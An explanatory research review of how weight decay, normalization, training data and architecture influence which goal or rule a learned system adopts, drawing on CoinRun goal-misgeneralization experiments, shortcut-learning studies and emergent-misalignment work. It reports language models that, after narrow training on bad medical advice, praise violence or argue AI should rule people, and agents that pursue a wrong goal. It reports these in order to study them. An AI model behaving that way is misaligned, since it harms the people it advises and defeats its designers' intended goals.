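Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which agents are rewarded for reaching a coin, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 500 levels and found that an L2 penalty on the weights and batch normalization both reduced overfitting to those levels and improved play on unseen ones. But the coin was at the far right in the unseen levels too, so an agent that ran to the end would have scored as well as one that went for the coin. The experiment therefore could not show which goal the agents had learned.

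Circuit efficiency also does not guarantee that weight decay favors the intended rule. Memorizing each new example requires larger weights, but an agent that runs to the end and one that goes to the coin can both handle a new training level without larger weights. Decay would then favor whichever of the two rules needs smaller weights.

There can also be more than two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

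### When the wrong rule needs smaller weights

The solution with the smallest norm can miss the intended goal, just as it missed the true rule in the earlier example with two weights. Suppose an agent decides whether to move right by adding two weighted signals, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. In training the two signals always occur together, with strengths of 1 and 3, and the weighted sum has to be 1. The weights with the smallest norm are then 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the end of the level, so 90% of the sum comes from the end-of-level signal.

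If the coin gave the stronger signal, the same preference would favor the intended goal. The outcome depends on how strongly the network's inputs represent each feature, which has nothing to do with what the designers want.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports this effect in a linear model trained with AdamW on 1,000 examples. One feature always predicted the label but needed larger weights than a shortcut, a cue that stops working outside the training data. The shortcut predicted the label only most of the time. Weak weight decay made little difference, and strong decay lowered test accuracy, apparently because it pushed the model toward the shortcut.

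*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization (2020)* explains why using a shortcut that sometimes fails can still reduce the norm. Classifying every example by the real features requires larger weights as the dataset grows, probably because larger datasets contain more hard cases. A classifier can avoid much of this growth by using the shortcut for most examples and the real features only for the few where the shortcut fails, so the solution with the smallest norm in this setting relies partly on the shortcut.

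The goal an agent learns depends on its earlier training as well as its final training objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then let the agents choose between pairs of objects. Agents still valued features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked those features.

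Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is hard to predict from general principles which feature an agent will follow.

### A harmful rule that needs a smaller update

The most direct comparison of a narrow and a broad solution comes from language models. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which further training on harmful examples from one narrow area makes a model harmful in general. For example, models trained on bad medical advice may praise violence or argue that AI should rule over people. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the phenomenon, according to the paper's published version.

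The team's research update on the forum LessWrong, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they produced a model that was harmful only in medicine. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the harm to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

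They succeeded by penalizing changes in behavior outside medicine:

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + β · (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

The KL divergence measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ, and is zero when the probabilities are identical. With a large β, up to 65% of the model's medical answers were bad, but none of its answers to the general test questions were misaligned. With a smaller β, a model could also seem harmless on general questions because it had learned the broad solution too weakly for it to show. Scaling up that model's weight changes brought the broad misalignment back.

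The researchers compared the narrow and broad solutions in three set-ups, each changing only layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One added a single vector to the residual stream. The other two added a low-rank update to the weights, built from 1 independent direction in one set-up and 32 in the other.

Efficiency was measured by multiplying each finished update by a range of factors and recording the training loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm than the broad one to reach its lowest loss. Even when each solution was scaled to its best norm, the broad one had lower loss on the medical examples.

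To measure stability, they added noise to an update x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y, where y is perpendicular to x.

If y has the same length as x, this turns the update without changing its norm. With ε = 0.6, it turns by about 37 degrees. In all three set-ups, the narrow solution's loss rose faster with noise than the broad one's. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the broad one. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which penalized selected internal features, misalignment eventually returned with continued training even though the penalty remained in place.

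In this case, a preference for small updates favors the worse outcome. But the norm in question is that of the update, not of the whole model. If W is the original weight matrix and Δ is the update, then

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖².

The middle term is negative when the update points against the original weights. Suppose W is (3, 4), with norm 5. An update of (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5 and raises the total norm to 5.5, while an update of (−0.6, −0.8) has norm 1 and lowers the total norm to 4. Ordinary weight decay on the full weights could therefore favor the larger update.

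Emergent misalignment also differs from goal misgeneralization. The training data were harmful, and a model that gives evil answers to questions is not necessarily pursuing a goal. In their talk, Soligo and colleagues described emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive, and said that other, unknown generalizations worried them more. They also acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize.

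### Objections and replies

One commenter on the LessWrong post was surprised that a generally evil model should be better at giving bad medical advice than a model trained to do only that. The researchers confirmed that the generally evil model had the lower training loss. They suggested that this is because a narrow model has to recognize that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and cross-entropy penalizes rare mistakes heavily.

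For example, suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 90%. Its average loss is 0.11. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 99% when it recognizes a medical question, which happens 95% of the time, and 1% otherwise. Its average probability is higher, at 94%, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.24.

The commenter replied that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. Another participant answered that slight uncertainty would be enough. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, so a narrow model has to hedge between good and bad advice, while a model that gives bad advice on every subject does not. If this is right, a rule can have a lower training loss simply because it lacks a condition. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that always moves right does not need to locate the coin.

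Another objection was that the loss comparison favored the broad solution from the start. The narrow model had to satisfy an additional penalty, so it would be expected to fit the medical data less well. This objection is reasonable, but it does not explain why training returned to the broad solution after the researchers removed the penalty, when it could have improved the narrow one instead.

Other commenters asked why a model would represent bad medical advice and admiration for dictators as parts of one concept. Soligo agreed this was an open question and said these models' concept of misalignment is broader than people would expect. One commenter suggested that the same breadth probably helps when companies train models to be helpful and harmless. A preference for the broad solution could therefore be useful when the training examples are good.

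### Changing the learning schedule or the penalty

A different training procedure might still find a narrow solution without a penalty on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. These included some that lowered the rate smoothly and others that repeatedly raised and lowered it.

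Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest difference in alignment score was 16 to 17 points on a set of 24 questions, but only about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or 320, so the larger difference was probably noise. Runs with lower training loss generally had worse alignment scores. The study did not vary weight decay or normalization, so the result shows only that changing the schedule was not enough for this model and dataset.

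Penalties on different quantities can have very different effects. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several while training a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful advice. One penalized the squared distance between the model's hidden vectors and those of the original model. Another penalized the KL divergence on the harmful training data. They also tried adding 5% of safe examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them poorly. These are the results for medical advice:

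| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty on hidden-vector changes | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The penalty on hidden vectors had almost no effect on either kind of answer, so it may have been too weak. The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning harmless arithmetic tasks in which the usual symbols had new meanings. The safe examples worked without that drawback. They added information about how the model should behave elsewhere, which limiting the size of its changes does not.

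### Weight decay, normalization and shortcuts

No study seems to have varied weight decay or normalization in a reinforcement-learning agent and then measured which goal the agent pursued. A few experiments have measured how much image networks rely on shortcuts, which is a similar problem without the goal-directed behavior.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, extend the norm-separation delay law to shortcuts. They argue that shortcuts need larger weights than real features, so moderate weight decay gradually removes the shortcuts. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they assume that the shortcut has the smaller norm. In their main experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with added borders, whose color matched the class 95% of the time, and tested them on images without borders.

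In a six-layer network without normalization, accuracy was 58–69% with the weakest decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with the strongest. These results do not support the prediction that moderate decay works best. In ResNet-18, a larger network, moderate decay did work best, with or without batch normalization. With moderate decay, ResNet-18's accuracy was 69.8% without normalization, 78.1% with batch normalization and 50.5% with group normalization, which rescales groups of features within each image.

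These differences come from one random seed. Batch normalization may also have helped the network recognize objects in general, without making it less reliant on the borders. Training the same networks on images without borders would separate the two effects.

Truong and Truong's result for a perfect shortcut is more relevant to CoinRun. When the border color always matched the class, accuracy on images without borders was 10.2%, chance level for ten classes. The training data didn't penalize the network for using the border, just as the CoinRun levels didn't penalize the agents for ignoring the coin.

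Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, found that the effect of weight decay can depend on how the input encodes the shortcut. A small network had to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Additional inputs carried a shortcut that matched the correct answer 95% of the time. Ortega either concentrated the shortcut in 4 inputs, like a colored patch in a corner, or spread it over 196, like a faint tint, with the same total norm. The table shows accuracy when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, for networks with equal training loss:

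| Optimizer | Shortcut in 4 inputs | Shortcut in 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |

With plain gradient descent, a stronger L2 penalty made the network rely more on the shortcut. AdamW resisted the concentrated shortcut much better but was much more vulnerable to the spread-out one. Ortega's explanation is that AdamW's decay roughly caps the size of each weight at B. A neuron's response to a shortcut spread evenly over k inputs can then be at most B√k, which is 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. An L2 penalty depends only on the total norm, so it has the same effect on both versions.

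The experiment used one simple task, and the effect faded when the shortcut was much stronger or less reliable. But the experiment shows that the same training rule can reduce or increase reliance on a shortcut, depending on a detail of the data that a designer may not know.

### Building a goal into the architecture

The best argument that architecture could still help is that some constraints exclude particular rules altogether. For example, a network that shares weights between its inputs cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. Designers who know the structure of the intended rule can choose a constraint to match it.

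A designer could try the same approach in CoinRun by building in mirror symmetry, so that flipping the screen from left to right always reverses the agent's horizontal moves. The agent then could not learn simply to move right. But it could still learn to run toward the end wall, or away from the side where it started, and both rules fit every training level. To exclude these too, the designer would have to anticipate them and find a constraint that rules out each one but still allows the agent to reach the coin.

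Goals such as honesty or helpfulness lack the kind of exact definition that lets a designer derive the symmetry of addition, and two people who agree on most examples may disagree about what the goal requires in a new situation. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended? (2025)* describes a similar limit for weight penalties. These penalties cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real feature that the designers have not identified, so they may suppress both. They work when the designers can accurately estimate that the shortcut has almost no causal effect on the answer.

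More varied training data can specify a goal without a formula. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on its usual location until its placement varied over a fairly large area.

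The choice of training levels can also be partly automated. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret (2025)* tested methods that select levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs past a coin has high regret on that level, so these methods would train it there more often. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way were more robust to goal misgeneralization than agents trained on randomly chosen levels. But the methods still need a reward that reflects the intended goal, and a supply of levels in which pursuing the wrong goal earns less.
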